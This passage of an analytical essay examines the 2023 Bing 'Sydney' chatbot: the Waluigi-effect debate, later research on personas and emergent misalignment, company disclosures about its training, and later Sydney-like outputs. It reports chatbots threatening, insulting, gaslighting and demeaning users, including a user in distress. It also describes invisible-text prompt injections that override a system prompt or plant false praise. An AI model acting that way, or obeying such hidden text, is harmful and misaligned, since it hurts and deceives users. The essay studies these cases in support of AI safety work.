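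A polite reply is consistent with both characters, because a rebel can behave well for as long as it suits him. But a single insult rules out the loyal assistant, who would never insult the user. Nardo concluded that a conversation can slide from the good character to the bad one but not back, and cited Hubinger's examples, in which Bing turned rude and never turned polite again. Nardo also called RLHF an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment, because a rebel who knows that raters are watching gives the same answers as a loyal assistant and gets the same scores.

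Commenters soon found a flaw in the asymmetry. A rebel can behave well, but good behaviour is still evidence against one. One commenter gave a slightly more abstract version of the following example. Suppose the loyal character is always polite, the rebel is polite half the time, and the two start out equally likely. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of the loyal character, so the rebel's probability falls to 3% after five polite replies and to 1 in 1,025 after ten. The chance of ever seeing a rude reply is at most 50%, however long the conversation runs.

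Another commenter defended part of the claim by pointing out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If it could see only the last ten replies, the rebel's probability would never drop below 1 in 1,025, and he would be bound to appear eventually. But each further reply would have only about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude, so it would take some 1,400 replies to reach an even chance of a rude one, whereas Sydney often needed fewer than ten. Nardo accepted that the slide was not inevitable but maintained that limited memory favours characters who can reveal themselves in a few words.

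The other half of the asymmetry is doubtful too. One commenter observed that good characters who pretend to be bad are a familiar device, like the gruff man with a heart of gold, so an insult does not rule out a decent character underneath. Nardo thought such characters improbable and not very reassuring, since they would still be deceivers. Bing users tended to stop and post a conversation once it had gone badly wrong, so there were few chances to see one recover. Sydney did recover at least briefly with Roose, when it talked sensibly about his rake.

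Sydney is also weak evidence for the claim that training a model towards a property makes the opposite easier to elicit, because it may never have had any RLHF. ChatGPT had more of this training, and it was much harder to turn into a hostile character. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that if a desirable property is simple and the training text already contains both it and its opposite, further training towards the property should not make the opposite any easier to elicit. Politeness seems to be such a property, since the internet already contains plenty of rude text.

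One commenter warned that if a model is told Sydney may not disagree with the user or discuss sentience, it will simulate a Sydney that needed such rules and probably despised them. But Microsoft added rules of that kind after the famous conversations, so the rules cannot have caused those conversations.

A milder version of Nardo's argument still holds despite these objections. After training for helpfulness, the characters that remain probable are those that have looked helpful so far, so any harmful one among them will probably be strange, as Sydney was. To test the stronger claim, that training for good behaviour makes bad behaviour easier to get, researchers needed to compare the same model before and after RLHF, an experiment one commenter proposed at the time.

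### What later experiments found

Researchers have since learned a good deal about how models represent characters. None of the experiments described here examined Sydney itself.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Most of it went away when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

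*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this much as janus might have. In its account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. The same code can suggest different authors depending on the context. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes them for a class is just doing what the teacher asked.

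Another explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts the network wherever doing so helps with the narrow task, and some of those adjustments may happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of both explanations on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Harmful training in four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of internal patterns related to persona, which the model had before that training began. This favours the idea that the bad character was already in the model.

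In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features, and compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning. They gave the name "toxic persona" to the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment. The model behaved worse when they amplified this feature and better when they suppressed it. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Further training on only a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

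In a later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open models and found that amplifying a single feature could make well-behaved ones give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the most influential features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Karnofsky's guess was about a different model, but it would require this mechanism.

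In another example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI catastrophe. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training had rewarded that goal, so the model had apparently given the kind of goal a fictional AI would hide. The researchers had introduced the idea of a secret, just as Roose had introduced the idea of a shadow self.

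These experiments support Nardo's claim that bad characters are readily available in a model, but not the claim that good training puts them there. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so it does not depend on first training a good character that can then be inverted. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to a model's early training text made the finished assistant behave better, whereas Nardo's argument might have led one to fear that it would behave worse.

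Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, identifies directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Marks and colleagues summarise the work as showing that fine-tuning, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all push a model along the same directions. If Bing's model worked similarly, its training dialogues, its hidden rules and its search results could each have produced the same sulky character, and the transcripts alone would not show which one did.

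### How a model slips out of character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map of a model's characters. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including lawyers, gamers and oracles. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They averaged the network's activity over the answers that stayed in role, then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most between roles.

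In all three models it ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters to reviewers and consultants, with the model's ordinary assistant manner close to the reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis", the difference between a model's average activity in its ordinary assistant manner and its average when fully playing other roles. When they shifted a model's activity slightly away from the Assistant end, it took on other identities more readily. For example, when Qwen was told that it was an economist, its answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Much larger shifts often made the models' writing theatrical and mystical.

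To test whether ordinary conversation could do the same, they had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of subject. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them steadily away from it. The models moved most when the user pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded that they describe their inner experience, or disclosed distress.

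Roose's questions about Sydney's rules and shadow self could almost have come from that list. But the *Avatar* quarrel began with a practical question about cinema times, the kind that kept these models in their assistant character. If Sydney stopped behaving like an assistant in that conversation, it must have been much less stable in the role than they were, as one would expect if Microsoft had trained it hastily.

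The experiment also counts against the idea that bad characters are attractors, meaning that a model which has slipped out of character will stay out. In the three models tested, the user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position. However, a user's messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

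Moving away from the Assistant end made harmful answers more likely, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the role mattered too. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. So distance from the Assistant might help explain why Sydney stopped behaving like a search engine, but not why it became the particular character it did.

Lu and colleagues also tried holding models in place. Their rule, applied at several layers of the network, was

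h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at a layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the activity lies, and τ is a floor. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. Activity at 8 stays the same, because the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0. Activity at 3 gives −2, so the rule adds 2, bringing it up to 5. The researchers tested this on prompts that use a role to extract harmful answers. Without the rule, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, the two models where the researchers applied it, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

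Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that a misaligned model does not necessarily have one coherent bad character. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Among the resulting models that did harm, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A model of the second kind could still be playing a character who does harm but sincerely believes he is good. Sydney, which told Curious_Evolver that it had been a good chatbot, may have been playing such a character. But the result makes it risky to infer a model's character from how it describes itself, and much of what people thought they knew about Sydney came from asking it about itself.

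### Does "only a character" mean "not misaligned"?

People who called Sydney a character often meant that there was nothing to worry about. The best argument for this goes back to *Simulators*. The misaligned AI that safety researchers fear keeps its goal when people try to change it. The network that wrote Sydney's threats, by contrast, would have written an apology just as readily after a different opening, and had no goal that depended on Sydney surviving past the end of the conversation. Wang and colleagues' few hundred harmless examples support this view, since GPT-4o's toxic persona seems to have been easy to train away. If Sydney was like that, Microsoft had given the model the wrong character to play and could fix the problem by giving it a different one.

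The best reply is that people always deal with the network through some character. Marks and colleagues argue that to simulate the Assistant, a model has to keep track of the Assistant's beliefs, goals and intentions, and that these largely determine what it does. The smuggler in janus's example chooses whom to bribe because the bribe will get the shipment across the border. If a chatbot's character chose its words for a similar reason, for example to frighten a user into silence, that would be goal-directed misalignment even if the goal belonged to the character. Shanahan and colleagues had already made a similar point about role-play that has real effects.

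The reassuring argument also assumes that nothing behind the character has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two possibilities. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the character without any purpose of its own. In the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the character as a mask for reasons nobody understands. They are unsure how far the first picture holds. If the second were true, we would learn nothing about the shoggoth from knowing that Sydney was a mask. Sydney's transcripts contain no particular sign of a shoggoth, but they would probably look much the same if there were one.

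Even if Sydney was only a character, it could still have been misaligned. It was misaligned in the broad sense, because the developers were responsible for choosing the character and did not want this one. Whether it was misaligned in the narrow sense depends on what the character was like. Sydney had a strong temperament but very little of a plan, which is a better reason to doubt that it was dangerous than its being fictional. A calmer character with a settled aim would have been much more of a threat, even if it had attracted less bad press.

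## What did Microsoft and OpenAI disclose, and which reading does it support?

In February 2023, outsiders were mostly guessing at how Microsoft had made Sydney. Microsoft and OpenAI have since answered some questions, and named employees, unnamed insiders and a witness in a lawsuit have answered a few more. These sources deserve different amounts of trust. A company has to stand by its official statements, but it chooses what to leave out. A manager on Twitter may be speaking loosely, and an unnamed source may be trying to shift blame. Some claims that people now repeat as fact began as outsiders' inferences.

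### The launch talk

In a talk for the launch, Sarah Bird gave the most detailed official description of how Microsoft prepared the model. Bird led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for new foundational technologies, and had been on an early "red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) that Microsoft and OpenAI assembled together. She said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning", and then described how Microsoft had tested the result.

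Microsoft used the new model to test itself by having it play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. It might, for example, ask for help planning an attack on a school. To identify bad replies, Microsoft took guidelines that expert linguists use for labelling text, rewrote them as instructions for the model, and revised them until the model and the experts largely agreed. The model could then label conversations by itself. Engineers could change Bing, run the simulated users again and see whether Bing failed less often.

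gwern drew two conclusions from the talk. Bird never mentioned reinforcement learning, which he found puzzling if Microsoft had used OpenAI's RLHF. He also asked how Microsoft could have produced thousands of violations so easily from a model with ChatGPT's training, when people had needed real ingenuity to jailbreak ChatGPT.

The second argument misreads Bird, who said that the simulated user held thousands of *potentially* harmful conversations to see how Bing would react, and gave no figure for how often it reacted badly. Her silence about RLHF is weak evidence that the model was trained without it. RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, and a speaker at a product launch could easily leave out the name of a training method. If there was an even chance that she would not mention RLHF when describing a model trained with it, her silence at most doubles the odds that this model was not.

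Her remark about working with OpenAI also fits poorly with gwern's account, in which the two companies were wary of each other and OpenAI gave Microsoft little more than a checkpoint. OpenAI might have contributed its own data or methods to the fine-tuning, or "partnering" might have meant only a few meetings.

The talk does help to explain how Microsoft missed Sydney's hostility. Parakhin, who was answering users' questions about Bing on Twitter, wrote that the company had set the model up to try to break itself, but that it was "not as creative as users" and "very nice by default". A polite simulated attacker that asks for bomb recipes will find out whether Bing supplies them, but it is much less likely to spend twenty messages needling Bing about its rules.

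### Confused speakers and changes of subject

In its official post on the first week of testing, Microsoft gave two causes for the unintended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Mirroring is a reasonable explanation for conversations in which the user was aggressive or intimate first. It doesn't explain the *Avatar* quarrel, in which the chatbot became rude while Curious_Evolver was still polite.

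Parakhin gave a more technical account of the confusion. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with tags marking who wrote each message. He said a problem with the tags made the model mix up who had said what in long chats and continue the pattern. Users could cause this deliberately by writing very rude or strange things for several turns.

In a less noticed remark, made when users asked for longer sessions, Parakhin wrote that the main problem was people who switched topics, because the model became confused and tried to continue the previous conversation. This is close to what happened when Roose asked about a rake. Readers who suspected that Sydney had goals saw a chatbot that would not be distracted, while Parakhin described the same behaviour as an ordinary fault. He thought another call to a model could detect the change of topic, but Microsoft was short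 of the computing capacity for it.

A manager defending his product has an obvious reason to prefer the mundane explanation. But he was describing a fault that affected users generally when they changed the subject, so it can't have had much to do with love. He could also see the problem across many users' chats, which outsiders could not.

Both explanations apply only to long chats. Parakhin wrote that most people used Bing for one to three turns and that Microsoft had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations. The threat against von Hagen appears to have been the chatbot's first reply. If so, neither confused tags nor a change of subject could have produced it.

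Parakhin also said that Bing used a cheaper model as much as possible to save capacity. Almost nobody in the dispute considered this. People compared screenshots as though one network had produced all of them, and gwern's observations about Sydney's poetry and repetition depend on that assumption. Some of the variation between Sydney's replies could have come from switching between models.

On 1 March, soon after Bing gave most users a switch between a more creative and a more precise mode, someone asked Parakhin what it changed. His reply on Twitter referred to "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". gwern took this as a sign that the earlier models had only been fine-tuned, since Parakhin would otherwise have had no reason to single out RLHF. But the phrase can just as naturally describe several models that had all been through both kinds of training, in different ways.

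The date is stronger evidence than the grammar. Microsoft had models with RLHF ready for nearly all its users only twelve days after it imposed the five-turn cap. gwern himself thought six months was a short time to build RLHF from nothing. So either OpenAI supplied those models, which he considered possible, or some RLHF was already under way when Sydney was threatening people.

### The trials in India

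Parakhin wrote in February that the hostility had been "a genuine surprise". Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type".

He was wrong about the feedback. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* pointed to complaints on Microsoft's own support forum, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently seen this behaviour months before Roose did. The main complaint, which Deepa Gupta posted on 23 November 2022, contained the exchanges about the rival AI and the secret mission. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied asked whether this was a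 Bing issue. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Semafor's reporter thought Microsoft could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts but should have expected trouble anyway, because in 2016 it had put a chatbot on Twitter and withdrawn it in less than a day, after it began posting racist abuse. gwern also argued that testing a chatbot on users who had no interest in breaking it was poor preparation for releasing it to people who did.

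Gupta's post is the best evidence that Sydney wrote this way before it became famous. The chatbot called her first threat to complain "a futile attempt" and told her she was "either desperate or delusional". It called the next one "a useless action" and told her she was "either foolish or hopeless". In February, American users complained of the same habit of repeating a sentence with small substitutions.

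It would help to know which model wrote those replies. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Parakhin had already tweeted that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a language model that Microsoft built with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that Bing had reached its current OpenAI model by "gradual iterations". If an older model wrote the insults to Gupta, the hostility began before GPT-4, and inadequate training of GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation. If it was an early GPT-4, her post shows only that the problem existed at least eleven weeks before the launch.

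The second possibility is plausible because Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India around that time. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's board had not known about the test, and that this contributed to its decision to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

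The Deployment Safety Board was a joint committee of the two companies that reviewed models before release, separate from the board of directors that governed OpenAI. In an official account of its safety practices, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the joint board's process in 2021 and had used it on several advanced models, "including GPT-4". Campbell and Microsoft can both be right if the review took place after the Indian test had begun. Neither account dates the review, so it is unclear whether the joint board had reviewed Bing's model by 7 February.

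The testimony shows that the companies let a model reach the public without waiting for their own review procedure. This makes it more plausible that they also rushed its training, but it is not direct evidence about the training. Even a careful review might have passed Sydney if the reviewers had relied on the kind of simulated conversation Bird described.

### What "an early GPT-4" means

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and on the same day Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. This official confirmation ended the argument over which model Sydney used. It also supported Hubinger's scary hypothesis, since he had guessed that Sydney ran on a newer and larger model than ChatGPT. However, OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the hypothesis still needed evidence that size caused Sydney's behavior.

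The dates the companies gave left open how early a version of GPT-4 Microsoft had received. Microsoft had written that OpenAI shared its next-generation model "last summer". OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it then spent about six months making the model safer and better behaved, partly with human feedback. gwern noticed that these dates barely fit together, because for Microsoft to have been trying the model in the summer, OpenAI must have shared it almost as soon as training ended, or sooner. He concluded that Microsoft had received a snapshot from partway through training, perhaps before any RLHF, since developers normally leave RLHF until the end. Another LessWrong commenter thought it more likely that Microsoft took the finished August model and did its own fine-tuning.

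Either reconstruction is a sensible guess about the summer, but the hostile conversations took place in February, after OpenAI had been improving GPT-4 for at least five months. Parakhin described the model behind Bing at launch as "the best model OpenAI has produced to date". If Microsoft took a newer copy in December, for example, it could have included months of OpenAI's RLHF. Neither company has published anything that shows whether Microsoft took a newer copy.

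An "early" GPT-4, as OpenAI used the term, was not necessarily a base model. In the safety document attached to its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI compared an early version with the released one. The early version gave dangerous answers that the released version refused to give, but OpenAI described it as already fine-tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft had that early version, and it declined to publish details of how it had trained any version of GPT-4.

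gwern also wondered whether Bing's model was quite the same thing as the GPT-4 in the report. The published test scores were better than he would have expected from Sydney. The price was awkward as well. OpenAI charged outside customers 3 cents per thousand tokens of input and 6 cents per thousand tokens of output, so a 300-token reply in a chat that had reached 4,000 tokens would have cost about 14 cents, and Bing was free. Microsoft ran the model on its own machines and did not pay list price, so this is only a hint that it was using something smaller or less finished.

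### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal published an article by Dotan and Seetharaman on the strained partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about the risk of rushing to launch a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 "that hadn't been given more training". OpenAI reportedly said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time, but Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

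This is the most direct evidence that Sydney had too little training, because it comes from people who apparently knew what had been done to the model and what OpenAI thought it still needed. But the sources are anonymous and their account reflects well on OpenAI after an embarrassing episode, so it would help to know which company they worked for. An insider inventing the warning afterwards could have made it just as specific, but the report is consistent with Microsoft's official admission that the version was early.

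gwern called the article "further proof" that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. It doesn't go that far. A model that has had a month of RLHF and needs five more also needs more training, and so does one that has had none. The article does not name the kind of training OpenAI had in mind.

Two other details in the article count against parts of gwern's argument. Microsoft was already working on putting OpenAI's technology into Bing when it learned, a few weeks ahead, that ChatGPT was coming, and its employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. This is further evidence that Microsoft had more than ten weeks. The article also reported that only a few select teams at Microsoft could see the model's code and weights. If the Bing team was one of them, it could have done more to the model than gwern supposed.

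### What Parakhin said in 2026

In April 2026, three years after the launch, Parakhin discussed Sydney in a podcast interview published as Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*. He was by then chief technology officer of Shopify. When the host spoke of a personality that had "emerged", Parakhin replied that almost nobody fully realised that Sydney's being Sydney "wasn't by accident". He said his team had put a lot of effort into "personality shaping", a practice he brought from the Russian company Yandex, where he had worked on a digital assistant named Alice. Sydney was therefore "not fully an emerging scenario". He said it was "a little bit edgy" because the team had learned from its experiments that a chatbot should be polite but slightly on edge, which "draws people in".

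The notes published with the interview present this as a lesson from "deliberately shaping AI character", which is a fair paraphrase if it isn't taken to mean that Microsoft designed the behaviour that made the news. Parakhin said the chatbot was meant to be edgy, but he did not say that anyone wanted it to threaten users, tell them they had been bad or urge them to leave their wives. He also conceded, with the words "not fully", that some of the personality emerged by itself. He did not explain how the shaping worked, whether through example dialogues, instructions to raters, the system prompt or a mixture of them.

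Parakhin's account is compatible with Microsoft's statement in 2023 that it had not intended the tone. A team could aim for a chatbot that teases people and get one that menaces them, particularly if it had tested mainly for accuracy, security and the standard list of harms, which Parakhin said were its focus. But he had reasons to emphasise different things at different times. In February 2023 he was managing a scandal, and it was natural to express surprise. By 2026 many people remembered Sydney with affection, and he could take some credit for making it interesting.

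The rest of his answer may matter more to the dispute. He repeated that Sydney first shipped in India and that its first version did not use an OpenAI model. He said people took that version for a prank because few of them knew about language models and they assumed a person was typing. He added that "even they were complaining" that the chatbot was gaslighting them.

He says those complaints were about the Turing-Megatron version. This contradicts his tweet about zero negative feedback, and after three years he may have confused two periods. If he is right, though, Sydney was denying obvious facts to users before OpenAI's model was involved. In that case, the character survived a complete change of network, so it must have come from something Microsoft carried over from one version to the next. Personality shaping is an obvious candidate, because Microsoft's example dialogues and hidden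 instructions could have given the same touchy character to whichever model it was using.

This would explain why a merely undertrained model had such a consistent personality, which gwern's hypothesis did not. It weakens the scary hypothesis less than it may seem to, because Turing-Megatron was also a very large model. The best-known version had 530 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model in the study by Perez and colleagues. But an older model that was "quite dumb by contemporary standards", as gwern put it, is unlikely to have been scheming to protect itself. Gaslighting from such a model looks more like behavior it had learned from its examples.

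### Has the missing RLHF been confirmed?

After Microsoft's announcement in March 2023, gwern added a sentence near the top of his comment saying that he had been right, and that Sydney's being a "non-RLHFed GPT-4 has now been confirmed". Microsoft had confirmed that Sydney was GPT-4, but not that it had been trained without RLHF.

gwern was more careful further down. In a later addition to the same comment, he wrote that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot "perhaps before any RLHF training at all" and that the model then got "little or no RLHF". Those are reasonable conclusions from the evidence he had. The difference between little and none is large, however, for someone who wants to know whether RLHF had been tried on this model and failed.

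Gwern also argued from Parakhin's silence. Parakhin often corrected mistaken claims about Bing on Twitter and followed people who had shared gwern's theory, yet he never corrected it. The argument has some force, since Parakhin did correct people about the leaked system prompt. But he never confirmed the theory either, and he may have been free to discuss a prompt that was already public but not a partner company's unreleased model.

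Bing ran on an early GPT-4, and OpenAI kept training GPT-4 with human feedback until about the time of its public release in March. Both facts are documented, and from them it is fairly safe to infer that Sydney had been through less of this training than the released GPT-4. The warning about insufficient training is well reported but anonymous. The claim that Sydney had no RLHF at all is still an outsider's inference. It could be true, and the way Bird and Parakhin talked about their work gives it some support. But the record would look much the same if OpenAI had given the model a modest amount of RLHF, or if Microsoft had received a model with RLHF and weakened its effect by fine-tuning on Microsoft's own dialogues. In the last case, gwern would have been wrong that the model never had RLHF, though the result would have been close to a model without it.

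The uncertainty matters less to Hubinger's hypothesis than it might seem. Even if Sydney had a little RLHF, its behaviour shows only that a little was not enough, and nobody had claimed that it would be.

### The three readings compared

The table compares each disclosure with the three readings. "Neutral" means the disclosure is about equally likely whether or not the reading is true.

| Disclosure | Who it comes from | Goals of its own | Too little training | Unstable character |
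|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's talk on fine-tuning and simulated attackers | Official statement | Neutral | Slightly for, as she did not mention RLHF | Neutral |
| Long chats confuse the model, and it mirrors tone | Official statement | Slightly against | Slightly for | For |
| Confused speaker tags and trouble with new topics | Named employee | Against, especially for Roose's chat | Slightly for | For |
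| RLHF models in use by 1 March | Named employee | Neutral | Unclear | Neutral |
| Gupta's complaint of November 2022 | A user, with Microsoft confirming the trials | Neutral | For, if the model was an early GPT-4 | For, more so if it was an older model |
| Bing ran on an early GPT-4 | Official statement | Slightly for, as Hubinger had guessed a larger model | For | Neutral |
| OpenAI warned that the model needed more training | Anonymous reporting | Neutral | Strongly for | Neutral |
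| GPT-4 reached India before the joint safety review | Named former employee, in court | Neutral | Slightly for, as a sign of haste | Neutral |
| Personality shaping, and complaints about an older model | Named former employee, three years later | Slightly against | Not enough alone | Strongly for |

Undertraining and an unstable character are compatible explanations for the evidence in this table. Microsoft appears to have given the model an edgy character and released it before anyone had trained it thoroughly enough to keep that edginess within limits. The disclosures contain the least information about goals, partly because no one at either company has described looking for them.

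Several records would settle most of the remaining questions. A dated list of training stages for the model Bing used in the second week of February would show whether it had been through RLHF and, if so, who had done it. The example dialogues and any instructions to raters would show how Microsoft shaped the personality, and whether the material the model learned to imitate already contained insults. Logs from India, with the model version attached to each conversation, would show whether Turing-Megatron had gaslighted people and which model told Gupta that she was doomed. OpenAI's warning, if anyone wrote it down, would show what sort of training OpenAI thought was missing.

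None of these papers could show whether Sydney was pursuing goals. To find out, researchers would need to run the February checkpoint again, with its original prompt and search results, in conversations designed to distinguish planning from temporary hostility.

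## Did Sydney reappear in later models?

In an addition to his comment under Hubinger's post, gwern predicted that Sydney would outlast the chatbot that had produced it. He called the character "immortal" because descriptions of it were all over the web. He thought it could come back in two ways, even if Microsoft changed its current model and deleted every mention of Sydney from its own training data.

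Sydney could reappear through search, because each hostile reply that a user posted gave Bing more to retrieve when somebody next asked about Sydney. This can happen within hours. It could also reappear through training, because companies collect web text to train new models, and articles and posts about Sydney would end up in the training data of models that Microsoft had nothing to do with. This takes much longer, but a model trained this way can produce the character without search. gwern didn't think it would take much text, because such behaviour must already have been fairly likely for a model to produce it the first time.

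In February 2023, gwern noticed that Bing's search was already retrieving his comment and janus's, and warned readers that the chatbot's replies after 16 February were no longer a clean test of anyone's theory. Later, Cristiano Giardina built a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which contained instructions in invisible text. When Bing read the page, the instructions overrode its system prompt and brought out a version of Sydney. Because Giardina wrote the text for that purpose, the site doesn't show that ordinary press coverage would also restore the character.

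### Copilot in February 2024

A year after the original episode, Microsoft's chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threatened users again. Some users got it to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. According to The Daily Dot, it told one of them, "You are my toy. You are my slave." Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's evil twin SupremacyAGI* includes a post by a user who said Sydney was back.

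Copilot's SupremacyAGI persona is weak evidence that Sydney reappeared. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) records that users had brought out the godlike persona with specific prompts, and Microsoft called it "an exploit, not a feature". The persona, a stereotypical AI overlord, was also not much like Sydney, which had asked users for apologies and affection.

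*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to avoid emoji because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, and did it three more times. It then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. In another exchange, the data scientist Colin Fraser asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for. Then it wrote that perhaps he didn't, and that maybe he was not a worthy person or even a human being, and finished with a devil emoji.

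Microsoft said that users had "intentionally crafted" such prompts to get past its safety systems. Fraser denied using any trick. The emoji request does look like a trap, since a chatbot that habitually used emoji was likely to fall into it, but it did not ask for cruelty. Copilot plausibly used the first emoji out of habit, then continued as the kind of character who would hurt somebody after being warned. Imitation on request explains SupremacyAGI but not these two replies.

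Copilot's replies also sound like Sydney. In one of Hubinger's original examples, the chatbot told a user it did not care whether they were dead or alive, and the string of sentences beginning with "maybe" in Fraser's example recalls Sydney's habit of repeating itself with small changes. gwern thought the earlier Sydney chats might have caused Copilot's behaviour. But Copilot was the same product under a new name, and users could apparently still reach the original Prometheus model through its creative mode until Microsoft removed that option in August 2024. If that model wrote the replies, they came from the original Sydney rather than from a new model that had picked up its behaviour from the web.

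### Llama and Kevin Roose

A model from another company would be a better test. On 2 August 2024, a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could write a rant about Roose in Sydney's voice. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) quotes what seems to be the same rant. It ended with "I hate Kevin Roose" and accused him of making Sydney "feel special and unique" and then manipulating it.

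janus thought alignment researchers should be very alarmed at how easily the model simulated Sydney without a single example in the prompt. Mowshowitz, in *AI #76*, admitted that he had not seen this specific thing coming, but he saw no reason to be surprised by it in a base model. By 2024 there was a great deal of text about Sydney for such a model to learn from.

Imitation on request therefore explains the Llama case almost completely. The case still confirms part of gwern's prediction, because Llama could not have played Sydney so readily unless its training data had included text about Sydney. But it does not show that Llama would act like Sydney without being asked to, such as when a user wanted cinema times.

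In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), gwern considered the Llama samples the most striking evidence so far. He also cited reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus brought up being a language model and wrote manipulative or threatening things. That description would fit many fictional AIs, so it is weak evidence that Sydney was the source. He expected Meta's next model, Llama 4, to have a stronger version of the character, because it would be trained on images and much of Sydney's writing survived only in screenshots.

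For commercial chatbots, his forecast is harder to check. He expected them to contain a strong Sydney that would take so much prompting to bring out that critics would say the prompt had created it. The critics would have a point. If both an easily elicited Sydney and a hidden one fit the forecast, almost no observation of a finished chatbot could count against it. Comparing two models that differed only in whether their training data included text about Sydney could provide evidence against it.

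Roose found that chatbots seemed to dislike him. Friends and readers sent him screenshots of answers to questions such as "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Roose theorized that the models had learned from coverage of his Sydney column to associate him with the downfall of a chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat".

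Gemini's answer doesn't need that explanation. The user asked for an opinion, and the reply is a fairly routine criticism of a journalist. Krueger and Osler regard such answers as a kind of gossip that passes from one chatbot to another, and they argue that, as far as they know, people had not been accusing Roose of manipulating Sydney. This is doubtful, because his questions about a shadow self had drawn criticism from the start, and many Bing users were furious about the limits Microsoft imposed days after his conversation. A model could have learned to express resentment of Roose on Sydney's behalf from text written by people who felt it.

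The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* describes how Roose then tried to improve his reputation by putting invisible white text on his website telling AI models to portray him favourably. Within days chatbots were praising him, though he could not rule out coincidence. He had also planted a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, which ChatGPT repeated but labelled as humorous and untrue.

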